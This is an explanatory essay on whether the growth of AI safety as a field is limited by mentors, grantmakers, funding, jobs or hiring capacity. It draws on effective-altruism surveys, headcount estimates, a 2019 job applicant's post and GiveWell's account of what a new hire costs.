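# Mentorship, vetting and absorption capacity as bottlenecks on the growth of AI safety

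## What it means for a field to have a bottleneck

AI safety aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People in the field worry most that humans will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, but also that someone will use such systems to make weapons or seize power. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, uses the term for both technical research and non-technical work such as policy. Technical researchers study how models work inside (interpretability), attack models to find their weak points, and build safeguards. The mix of research has shifted with the technology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same years, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat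 modelling rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. An employer short of researchers in 2025 was therefore looking for rather different people from one in 2020.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Its members tend to favour problems that are big, solvable and neglected, the three criteria that organise 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Judging how neglected a problem is means counting the people and money already devoted to it and estimating what one more person or dollar would add, so people who are used to doing this take naturally to arguments about bottlenecks.

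### Who employs the field and who pays for it

AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities all employ safety researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. The nonprofits include Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and METR, which measures what models can do. The government institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws safety papers from a list of 35 labs that includes all four kinds of employer.

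People move between organisations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, took 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places where alumni went. So one organisation often pays to train people whom another will employ. Alexander Berger, the head of the funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government institutes have struggled to keep the staff they attract.

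Companies and governments pay their own staff, but nonprofits, fellowships and independent researchers depend largely on philanthropy. The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what people in the field have written about hiring, says Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are smaller. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than any of these and has made AI resilience one of its main areas.

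Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. (Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, provided the second figure privately.) For 2026, 80,000 Hours reports a plan to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety, whereas Coefficient Giving (2026), in a hiring notice, described about $1 billion as covering both AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. Total philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 was probably less than $5 billion.

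### How many people work on it

The most detailed public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. Its figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Hilton (2023) estimated 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, so the number was very uncertain.

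McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and output, and made what he called an intuitive guess of its size. The method misses people who occasionally do safety work at a larger company, and it includes groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, that study much besides catastrophic risk. One commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were all higher than his old ones, and inferred that the present count might be too low by 50% to 100%. Part of the rise occurs because the new model gives each organisation its current size from the year it was founded, so that Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes the field's growth look slower than it was.

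The company figures are the least certain. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough count and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, puts the number at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies (the same three plus xAI), with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. There is no agreed definition of a safety job, which probably explains much of the gap. Replacing McAleese's figures for these companies with Olson's would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

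The figure of 1,100 also looks too low for another reason. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 alumni of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now work full-time in the field. If both numbers were right, about nine in ten people in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours refers to a few thousand people focused on the most important challenges from AI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd is confident that thousands, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Yet 80,000 Hours elsewhere estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable figure for 2026. The figure of 1,100 was probably close to the minimum for 2025, and the field may have been two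 or three times as large.

In 2017 the field had a few dozen full-time workers. Its funding and staff have both grown many times over since then, but these totals are too rough to show which one limited the other's growth.

### The definition, and two organisations

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose increase would raise total output most, given the current amounts of all other inputs. Inputs are measured in different units, such as mentors and dollars, so a careful comparison uses increases that cost about the same.

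Writers in effective altruism usually explain the idea with two imaginary organisations, described in *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference entry on the movement's online forum. Each has ten staff and wants to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. Organisation B has less than $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, so it cannot afford to hire the several suitable people who have written to ask for work. A is talent-constrained and B is funding-constrained. A donation to A would achieve little, and so would sending B another good candidate. Most real organisations are somewhere between the two.

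A field that trains newcomers needs mentors, the experienced researchers who guide a newcomer's choice of problems, methods and career steps. It needs evaluators for vetting, which means judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund. It also needs jobs for the people it trains, in organisations with enough managers and office staff to run them. Together these inputs set the field's absorption capacity, the number of new people it can put to good use in a given time.

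Each shortage has different signs. When money is scarce, organisations turn away people they want to hire. When suitable applicants are scarce, jobs stay unfilled and mentors have free places. A lack of mentors keeps able people out of programmes that could afford to take them, and a lack of evaluators delays proposals even when there is money to fund them. If there are too few jobs, people do well in training and then leave the field. Rejected applicants can't see these differences, because rejection letters read much the same in every case. High rejection rates are therefore weak evidence about which input is scarce.

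Applicants are also hard to count. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety jobs that draw hundreds of applications and still go unfilled, because only a small fraction of the applicants have what the employer wants and those few have other offers. Whether the field is short of people therefore depends on the standard employers set.

### An invented example

Suppose that in one year 400 able people want to become AI safety researchers. The field has 60 mentors, each with 3 places, so it can train 180. It has money for 150 people and 100 open jobs. Every new researcher needs one of each: a mentor's place, funding and a job. All these numbers are invented, and the output is simply the smallest of them:

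new researchers = min(400, 60 × 3, 150, 100) = 100

Jobs are the bottleneck. The table shows what happens when the field doubles one input or several.

| Change | Able applicants | Mentor places | People funded | Jobs | New researchers | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 180 | 150 | 100 | 100 | Jobs |
| Double the applicants | 800 | 180 | 150 | 100 | 100 | Jobs |
| Double the jobs | 400 | 180 | 150 | 200 | 150 | Money |
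| Double jobs and money | 400 | 180 | 300 | 200 | 180 | Mentors |
| Double jobs, money and mentors | 400 | 360 | 300 | 200 | 200 | Jobs |

A recruitment drive that doubles the number of applicants leads to 400 more rejections and no more researchers. Doubling the number of jobs adds 50 researchers instead of 100, because funding becomes the limit. If the field then doubles its funding, the number of mentors becomes the limit, and if it doubles that too, the number of jobs becomes the limit again.

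Evaluators can be a bottleneck in the same way. If the funder has money for 150 people but its staff have time to assess only 80, output drops to 80 and the money for the other 70 goes unspent. This looks like a shortage of money to the people waiting for an answer.

### Why "the" bottleneck is a claim about the margin

The minimum rule is too strict, because a field can often make up for a scarce input by using more of a plentiful one, such as money to attract people. *Constraints on effective altruism* cites a 2014 argument by Vipul Naik that organisations which complain of a lack of talent may be paying too little, though other considerations count against it. Organisation A might have found its hire within a month by offering twice the salary.

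Mentors' time also has partial substitutes. A research manager supervises researchers' progress and planning without setting the scientific direction, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If research managers in the invented field took over enough routine work that each mentor could guide four people instead of three, the limit would rise from 180 to 240 with no new mentors.

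The picture is more mixed for evaluators. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wants to hire more grantmakers, the people who investigate, shape and recommend grants. A commenter on his appeal for applicants, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in people from the community as grantmakers for a month or two, and that they move millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that such people respond to applications as they arrive, and that finding a gap nobody has proposed to fill, then recruiting a founder to fill it, takes far more time and background knowledge. Temporary staff can therefore do part of a permanent grantmaker's job, but perhaps not the part he values most.

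Other inputs complement each other. Muehlhauser is happy to hire people straight out of university, but he can hire only so many before his teams need more experienced managers. Each junior hire adds grantmaking time but uses up management time, so the tenth is worth less than the first unless he also hires a manager.

The supply of mentors is nearly fixed over one year, but over five or ten years some of this year's newcomers will become mentors themselves. Turning newcomers away for lack of supervision therefore reduces the future supply of mentors.

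When inputs can substitute for one another, an extra unit of any of several inputs would help, and the bottleneck is the one whose next unit would help most. A claim about the bottleneck therefore applies only to a particular date and a particular part of the field. An input can also be essential without being the bottleneck, as in the invented example, where one more applicant adds nothing even though there would be no researchers without applicants.

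This is why people can name different bottlenecks at around the same time without contradicting each other. In March 2026, *How much technical talent is there?* named access to technical talent as the bottleneck and set out to test whether IT consulting firms could supply it. Two months later, Muehlhauser named grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, also from that spring, describes a good supply of junior researchers but separate shortages of senior researchers, grantmakers and operations staff. The consulting study looked for people who can carry out difficult alignment and evaluation work "at production speed", which sounds much closer to a senior researcher than to a newcomer.

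### The claim at issue

From 2019 onward, a number of people in effective altruism and AI safety argued that the field had enough willing and able newcomers but too few mentors to guide them, evaluators to vet them and their projects, and places in organisations that could employ them. If they are right, we should find that recruiting more applicants mostly adds rejections, that many of the people whom programmes and employers reject could have done useful work, and that money spent on an extra mentor or grantmaker achieves more than the same amount spent on outreach. Others think the field lacks well-defined problems for newcomers to work on, in which case more mentors would soon run out of things to assign. Still others suspect that talk of bottlenecks gives an insular community a respectable reason to keep outsiders out.

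## From "talent gaps" to limited capacity, 2015 to 2020

Effective altruism began as a movement about giving money away. GiveWell, its most successful organisation, recommended charities to donors, and the movement's most distinctive career advice was to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate part of the salary. In November 2015, Benjamin Todd called this focus on money one of the community's more serious mistakes in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. People in the movement argued about the phrase "talent gap" for years afterwards.

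### The 2015 forecast

Todd defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. He restated this for economists using elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. In these terms, a talent gap exists when the elasticity for a type of worker is much higher than the elasticity for the money that would hire such workers at market rates. The definition covers one type of worker at a time, so a cause could badly need machine learning researchers and have no use for more philosophers.

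Todd expected the gaps to widen because he thought funding would grow faster than the number of capable people. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give $8 billion. At a 5% return, $8 billion grows by $400 million a year, so the funder would have to give away more than that to shrink it. Todd also thought donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, since many of them had only just begun lucrative careers. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable researchers, managers and founders as quickly.

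AI safety was one of Todd's examples. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Coefficient Giving had added only $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. He added in a footnote that a computer scientist who doesn't care about the risk is hard to employ on safety research, because the questions are poorly defined and an employer can't easily tell from day to day whether the work is going well.

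The $1 million is good evidence that there was more money available than good proposals to fund in 2015, but it doesn't show why. A lack of researchers or of workable problems would have had that effect, and Todd mentioned that some funders doubted whether the research was tractable at all.

He also wrote that newcomers could not close the gap quickly, because the community needed time to involve them, check their skills and "come to trust them enough to fund them", and to build "organisational capacity". In the 2015 article, he thus gave limited vetting and absorption capacity, which others later proposed as the true bottlenecks, as reasons the talent shortage would last.

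### What a hire was worth

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by surveying employers. Its first survey, reported in *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), covered 16 organisations in August 2016. The question about trading donations for hires did not make clear whether the donations were annual or one-off, and 80,000 Hours could say only that the median answer was probably between $77,000 and $307,000.

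The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), had a better question. Most of its 38 respondents answered at a forum for the movement's leaders in Oakland that August. They imagined that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for three years, and named the sum of money that would have exactly made up for the loss. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports 37 people's answers to nearly the same question, except that they imagined the person having to stop work for the next three years.

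| Compensation for losing a recent hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

Junior hires included research assistants, events organisers and administrators, while senior hires were mostly chief executives and directors of research or operations. Only 23 to 27 people answered each of these questions, and many of them worked at groups with little or no connection to AI, such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Eighteen respondents in 2018 also estimated what Coefficient Giving should pay to add one person able to get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research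 Institute. Their median answer was $2.5 million.

These sums are many times larger than the salaries, and according to 80,000 Hours, people in the movement widely discussed the 2017 figures and largely accepted them. But the sums are poor evidence of a shortage of applicants, because the question is about an employee whom the organisation has already selected and trained. Replacing that employee would take up more senior staff time, so if that time is scarce, leaders would name a high figure even if they had plenty of good applicants.

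80,000 Hours also doubted the estimates, because respondents had answered quickly, had not considered what else the money could buy, and in 2018 may have been influenced by the previous year's results. When it returned to the subject in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, the first of its four explanations was that the estimates might be wrong. A reader suggested dropping the question. A later survey of the movement's leaders, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, includes more useful questions. On average, respondents valued filling a role, compared with leaving it empty, at $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. They valued their first-choice candidate at $88,737 more than their second choice for a junior post, and $455,278 more for a senior one. On those averages, the runner-up would have supplied about two-thirds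 of the value of filling either post.

The 2017 and 2018 surveys also included cruder measures that don't depend on the value of existing staff. The median respondent in 2017 thought that doubling their organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let it do 40% more. On a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated their organisations 2.6 for talent constraint and 1.1 for funding constraint in 2017, and 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018. So they felt the lack of people more than the lack of money, but by a much smaller margin than the dollar values imply.

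Twenty respondents in 2018 said their own organisation would need more managers over the next five years, up from 15 the year before, and mentions of operations staff doubled from 10 to 20. In the 2017 comments, one leader said the bottleneck was "coming to trust and train people", and thought there was no shortage of people who could eventually do the work. Another believed that more qualified people "just don't really exist". A respondent in 2018 wanted more senior figures to mentor junior people. 80,000 Hours noticed that many organisations reported no serious shortage of money or talent, and guessed that some of them lacked "management capacity" or "insights".

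### Nine misconceptions

Complaints about the phrase were growing by then. In May 2018, *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that the balance between people and money varied so much between causes that a judgement about the whole movement couldn't help anyone choose a career. In October, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* tried to explain why organisations that valued their staff so highly still hired slowly and turned away people who looked qualified.

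Todd largely retracted the phrase on 12 November 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. He wrote that problem areas lack specific skills and rarely lack talent in general. AI safety was short of machine learning researchers capable of "field-defining work", policy experts fit for influential government posts, strategy researchers who could bring order to a field without settled methods, and people who could run the operations of a small nonprofit. Employers struggle most to fill roles with the narrowest requirements, so a talent gap may mean that most people can't easily contribute. The phrase had also implied that anyone who failed to get a job wasn't talented.

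Todd's third point, that a shortage of money and a shortage of skilled people are not opposites, matters most here. An organisation with enough money and suitable candidates, a case that the imaginary organisations A and B leave out, may still be unable to grow because its managers can't supervise anyone else, because coordinating a larger staff would cancel out the gains, or because its leaders haven't worked out what the next employee should do. 80,000 Hours said that several organisations in the 2018 survey had described themselves as short of neither money nor skills. Conversely, an organisation with a simple plan that needs many expensive specialists could lack both money and people but have spare management capacity.

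Several of the other points concerned what a shortage means for job seekers. A typical hiring round accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times keener than average to hire would still reject at least 70%. An organisation can value its existing staff highly without making hiring its top priority, because hiring rounds are slow, costly and risky. Higher pay doesn't always solve the problem either. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract one more person, hiring that person costs it about twice the old salary. The remaining points were that bottlenecks are a matter of degree, differ between problems, affect universities and governments as well as effective altruist nonprofits, and can change within a couple of years.

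The article also gives a definition that 80,000 Hours and other organisations had sometimes used, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This definition assumes the person can get the job, so it doesn't measure a new graduate's chances of being hired, even if every organisation in the movement met it.

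### Twenty applications

Three months later, in February 2019, an anonymous applicant described hiring from the applicant's side in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a post on the EA Forum. The post lists 20 positions and no offers. Seventeen applications failed, one of them because the employer hired nobody, and the applicant abandoned the other three. The itemised hours come to 298, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work, and the applicant guessed that searching for openings and looking into visas would roughly double the total. Employers paid for some of the time in four cases.

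| Position | How far the applicant got | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FHI research scholars programme | Second work test | 50 |
| Biosecurity grant for early-career researchers, Coefficient Giving | Rejected at the only stage | 40 |
| Chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill | Two-day work trial, final stage | 32 |
| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute | Work trial, final stage | 32 |
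| Research analyst, Coefficient Giving | Work test | 22 |
| The other 15 | From no reply to final interview | 122 |

The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They had reached the final stage five times. They also knew several other people with excellent academic records and a strong commitment to the movement who had each applied for at least five such jobs and been rejected every time. If people like that could not get hired, it was unclear who the talk of talent gaps was meant for.

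The post drew a strong reaction mainly because many readers had followed the same advice. The applicant caricatured that advice, while admitting that nobody had literally put it this way: the long-term future matters most, it doesn't need your donations, it badly needs people, and then, twenty applications later, "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". The post spread so much further than the applicant expected that they removed their name from it. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to it, some from 2026. Two posts that followed in early March 2019 offered rival explanations. One argued that the movement lacked people to vet candidates and projects, and the other, Jan Kulveit's *What to do with people?*, that it lacked ways to put large numbers of people to work. Later that month, *The career and the community* (2019) argued that the phrase "talent-constrained"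 was very misleading and had left talented recent graduates without jobs and disillusioned with the movement.

The post is limited evidence because it records one person's applications, and the jobs varied widely. They included research assistant to a philosopher, support for local groups, grant evaluation, biosecurity research and operations. None was in technical AI safety, and the closest was project manager for GovAI, then part of FHI. Someone hired at the third attempt would also have had less reason to write such a post. One commenter had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and received three offers, from a summer research fellowship, an AI safety camp and the FHI programme that turned the first applicant down. That commenter had also spent a week and between $1,000 and $5,000 on a trip from Germany to San Francisco to get career advice, which not every newcomer could afford.

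The complaint has continued even though circumstances have changed since 2019. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum post from July 2025, describes about 25 job applications made since January and reports that each job attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200.

### What leaders said in 2019

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put a notice on its older articles, including the one from 2015, warning that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion. That summer it ran a new survey of the leaders' forum's invitees with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum. Thirty-three of 56 people replied. The published results no longer included a dollar value for hires.

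The survey's scale for talent ran from 1 to 5 and, unlike the earlier one, defined its end points. A score of 5 meant the organisation couldn't get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good ones. A score of 1 meant it could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. So an organisation with many strong applicants but nobody to supervise new staff should have scored low on talent constraint. Even so, the scores for both talent and money barely changed from 2018.

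Leaders were also asked to comment on what else constrained them. Of the 17 published answers, 11 concerned managing, mentoring, training or absorbing new people. One organisation said it would have hired more researchers if it could have offered better supervision and guidance on research priorities. Another said that training people for new kinds of work held it back much more than the supply of good candidates did. Because the question was about constraints other than money and talent, some answers of this sort were to be expected, but it did not steer leaders towards this one in particular. A few leaders said instead that their work was so open-ended that they struggled to find the right direction, whatever staff or money they had.

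Demand for operations staff, which had topped the list in 2018, fell more than demand for any other skill. That supports Todd's point that a specific shortage can ease quickly.

### Todd's three stages

By late 2020 Todd had fitted all this into a three-stage history of the effective altruism movement, which he set out in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a podcast from 80,000 Hours. Around 2012 the movement lacked money. The staff of 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year, and an extra $100,000 would have covered four of their salaries. Then Coefficient Giving and a few billionaires arrived, and there was more money than people to use it. In the third stage, which Todd dated to the previous couple of years, the movement had plenty of interested and generally able people, but it lacked particular skills and the organisational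 capacity to find, train and manage the right newcomers.

The second stage helped cause the third. Todd argued that money and managers are complements, because a funder that wants to expand quickly needs someone to hire, train and oversee new people. The more money there is, the more each additional manager or grantmaker can achieve. He compared effective altruism with Teach For America, which places large numbers of graduates in American schools every year. Effective altruism had nothing that could take in a thousand people and train them to do something useful. He thought a new graduate without special skills might find it slightly harder to get a job in 2020 than in 2016.

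Todd also believed in 2020 that the surplus of money had shrunk, because the number of people had perhaps tripled in four years while no new donor on the scale of Dustin Moskovitz had appeared. He reversed this judgement within a year. In the summer of 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Much of the increase came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and from rising technology shares. He put the number of active members at 7,400. To illustrate the change he compared the income that the capital could yield for ever, at 2% a year, with the cost of employing 30% of the members at $100,000 each:

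annual surplus = 2% × committed funds − 30% × members × $100,000

For 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, the surplus is $200 million minus $75 million, or $125 million. For 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 people, it is $1 billion minus $225 million, or $775 million. Todd called these numbers semi-made-up and warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value; it went bankrupt in November 2022. His figures imply that FTX accounted for about $18 billion of the $46 billion. Without FTX, the formula still gives a surplus of roughly $335 million, so on these assumptions FTX accounts for only part of the growth since 2015.

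Donors, however, were giving away only about $420 million a year, just over 1% of what they had committed. Annual giving had grown 2.6-fold since 2015, while commitments had grown 4.6-fold. Coefficient Giving, which provided about 60% of the money, had kept its spending steady for several years after 2017 while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff. Todd concluded that the movement most needed researchers who could think of large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could assess them. He described these shortages as bottlenecks in ideas, management and vetting.

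Junior jobs depended on the same people, because someone in a leading role has to create each one. Todd estimated from a quick count of 80,000 Hours' job board that about 240 suitable posts opened each year, while perhaps 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such work. This ratio of four to one is very rough and ignores outside candidates and jobs elsewhere, but it fits the experience of the applicant in 2019 much better than the phrase "talent gap" does.

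### Did the facts change, or the words?

Some facts did change. Todd was right about Coefficient Giving, whose grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. His forecast that earning to give would grow tenfold in a couple of years looks much too high, since 22 such donors surveyed by 80,000 Hours expected their giving to grow by 28% a year. The number of members roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021. And 80,000 Hours reported in 2018 that some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best of them. This is the most direct evidence of a shift from too few candidates to too little capacity, but it is an impression, and nobody seems to have counted applicants per job in both 2015 and 2019.

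The leaders' ratings don't show the shift. Their score for talent constraint rose slightly in 2018 and hardly moved in 2019, but it should have fallen if junior candidates had become plentiful and nothing else had changed. The most likely reason is that leaders were thinking of managers and experienced researchers, who stayed scarce throughout. A shortage of managers is a shortage of both talent and capacity, so someone could report the same problem as a "talent gap" in 2017 and as "limited management capacity" in 2019.

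Junior applicants probably went from scarce to plentiful sometime between 2016 and 2018. The shortage of senior people stayed much the same, but people described it more precisely. This made a practical difference, because a graduate who hears that a field lacks managers, rather than talent in general, may get some experience before applying for a job in it.

Technical AI safety fits this history less well than the rest of the movement does. In the 2020 podcast Todd still used it as his example of a field short of people, because DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits had money to hire and anyone good enough could usually find a position. Koehler and colleagues attributed the shortage to skill and motivation, since good safety research requires people who care about the problem and can choose useful questions, and such people take years to develop. By that account, the field in 2020 had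 room for more trained researchers than it could find, so the next thing to examine is the supply of people able to train them.

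## Why organisations turn away people they could use

In October 2018, 80,000 Hours guessed that the organisations in its surveys had together hired 30 to 50 people over the past year, which is slow for employers who valued recent hires so highly. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* attributes much of this to the work it takes to turn an applicant into a colleague others can rely on. 80,000 Hours referred readers to GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, from August 2013, for more detail.

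GiveWell explained in an article that hiring generally sacrifices staff time now for staff time later, with a payoff that is hard to forecast. It was answering people who often asked why it didn't hire more staff when it had the money, and who assumed that a new employee would at worst leave its output unchanged. The article offers little data, because GiveWell couldn't discuss individual employees in public, and it draws mainly on two directors' experience of running a small charity evaluator. But the head of a research institution with a similar budget commented that all of it rang true. MATS, which runs a research fellowship for newcomers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and AI safety employers described many of the same difficulties.

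### From vacancy to independent work

Senior staff start spending time on a hire before they have anyone to interview. At GiveWell, they rarely assigned work they hadn't already done a fair amount of themselves, because otherwise they couldn't teach it or judge whether someone had done it well. In a new area of research, they could make many false starts before they had a task stable enough to hand over, and sometimes GiveWell couldn't hire because it had no suitable work to assign. When it did have work, it searched for candidates mostly through people it trusted. Six to twelve months or more could pass between the start of a search and a new employee's first day, and by then the job might have changed. Starting analysts in 2013 did very different tasks from analysts starting a year or two earlier.

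Selecting people also takes senior staff time. GiveWell found that CVs and interviews of an hour or two predicted performance extremely badly: some outstanding employees had looked borderline, and some apparent stars turned out to be a poor fit. It therefore preferred trial periods, which reveal more but take more senior time. In AI safety, according to MATS, the evidence that counts most is having worked with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement the employer trusts. Ordinary academic references help little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship can be too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Employers usually find out when they have hired the wrong person, but they seldom learn that someone they rejected would have been good.

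New employees then need training, which at first takes more time than they save. A senior person gains nothing from research they have to redo. GiveWell ran into serious problems when it relied on new employees' work without checking it, and senior staff had to find out what had gone wrong. It responded by training and evaluating people intensively from the start, with regular meetings about their performance. Some hires and trial hires still took more work to train and manage than they contributed.

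New staff gain skill faster than they gain their employer's trust. A new analyst at GiveWell began with tasks that were easy to assess and moved on to harder ones after doing those well. 80,000 Hours described "trust bottlenecks", in which many projects keep new staff away from high-stakes work until they have had long training and mentorship, because someone who usually performs well can still make a serious mistake through inexperience. Until then, a senior person has to check the work, do it themselves or leave it undone.

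The effort put into a new employee becomes worthwhile when they can do crucial work alone, and especially when they can recruit and train others, which adds to what GiveWell called "capacity for capacity building". GiveWell said the benefits from its successful hires had been worth many times the effort. If an employee leaves after a year, the organisation loses most of those benefits.

Some work avoids nearly all of this. GiveWell found it much easier to pay outsiders for bookkeeping and simple web development, because it could specify exactly what it wanted and judge from a CV who could do it. Research, communications and management met neither condition. This suggests that turning money into staff should be hardest in the parts of AI safety where nobody can yet write down what good work looks like.

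### What a hire can cost

A bad hire can do damage beyond the wasted training time. 80,000 Hours warned that one unhappy recruit, even after leaving, can lower a whole team's morale and temporarily cancel out what several good recruits have added. Letting someone go also takes time. GiveWell felt responsible for people who had left a job or moved to join it, so when things went badly it would explain the problem, explore whether a different role might suit them and give them enough notice to find other work.

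Even good hires make an organisation harder to run. When a staff grows from 20 to 25, the number of pairs of people who might duplicate work or fall out rises from 190 to 300, a 58% increase for 25% more people. Splitting the staff into teams reduces the number of pairs that matter, but each team then needs a manager.

Written rules can replace some managers, though probably not in AI safety. *Challenges in Scaling EA Organizations* (Davidmanheim, 2018) uses James Q. Wilson's classification of organisations by whether managers can observe the staff's work and its results. A social security office can run largely on procedures because its managers can observe both. Managers in a policy organisation can often observe neither, so they must depend on their staff's judgement and shared aims. Work on long-term risks has the same difficulty because success is hard to measure in the short term, which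 gives employers reason to insist on candidates they already trust.

An invented example shows how these costs combine. Suppose a proven employee is worth $1,000,000 to an organisation, after salary. A new hire has a 60% chance of becoming equally valuable and a 40% chance of failing and doing $200,000 of harm. Either way, senior staff spend 300 hours on the hire, and each of those hours would otherwise have produced $1,000 of value, for instance through fundraising or meetings with officials. The expected value of hiring is:

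0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.4 × $200,000 − 300 × $1,000 = $220,000

The organisation would give up $1,000,000 to keep the proven employee, but a new hire is worth less than a quarter of that. Both figures are correct because the employer judges them at different times. The $1,000,000 is an ex post value, judged after the employer has learned how the person turned out. The new hire's value is ex ante, judged while the person may still fail and before anyone has spent the 300 hours. In its 2017 and 2018 surveys, 80,000 Hours asked leaders only for ex post values, and many readers took the answers as a guide to what the next applicant would be worth.

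The example also shows why employers are so selective. A candidate with a 70% chance of success is worth $340,000, about 50% more than one with a 60% chance, while hiring one with a 40% chance loses $20,000. The value of senior time matters just as much. If an hour were worth more than about $1,730, even the candidate with a 60% chance wouldn't be worth hiring.

### Hiring slots

On these numbers the organisation should still hire everyone with a 60% chance, since each is worth $220,000, but its senior staff run out of time. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the groups it surveyed all had fewer than 30 staff and could integrate new people only so fast. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had advised 80,000 Hours itself to hire slowly. An organisation that sets a maximum growth rate has, in effect, a fixed number of hiring slots each year.

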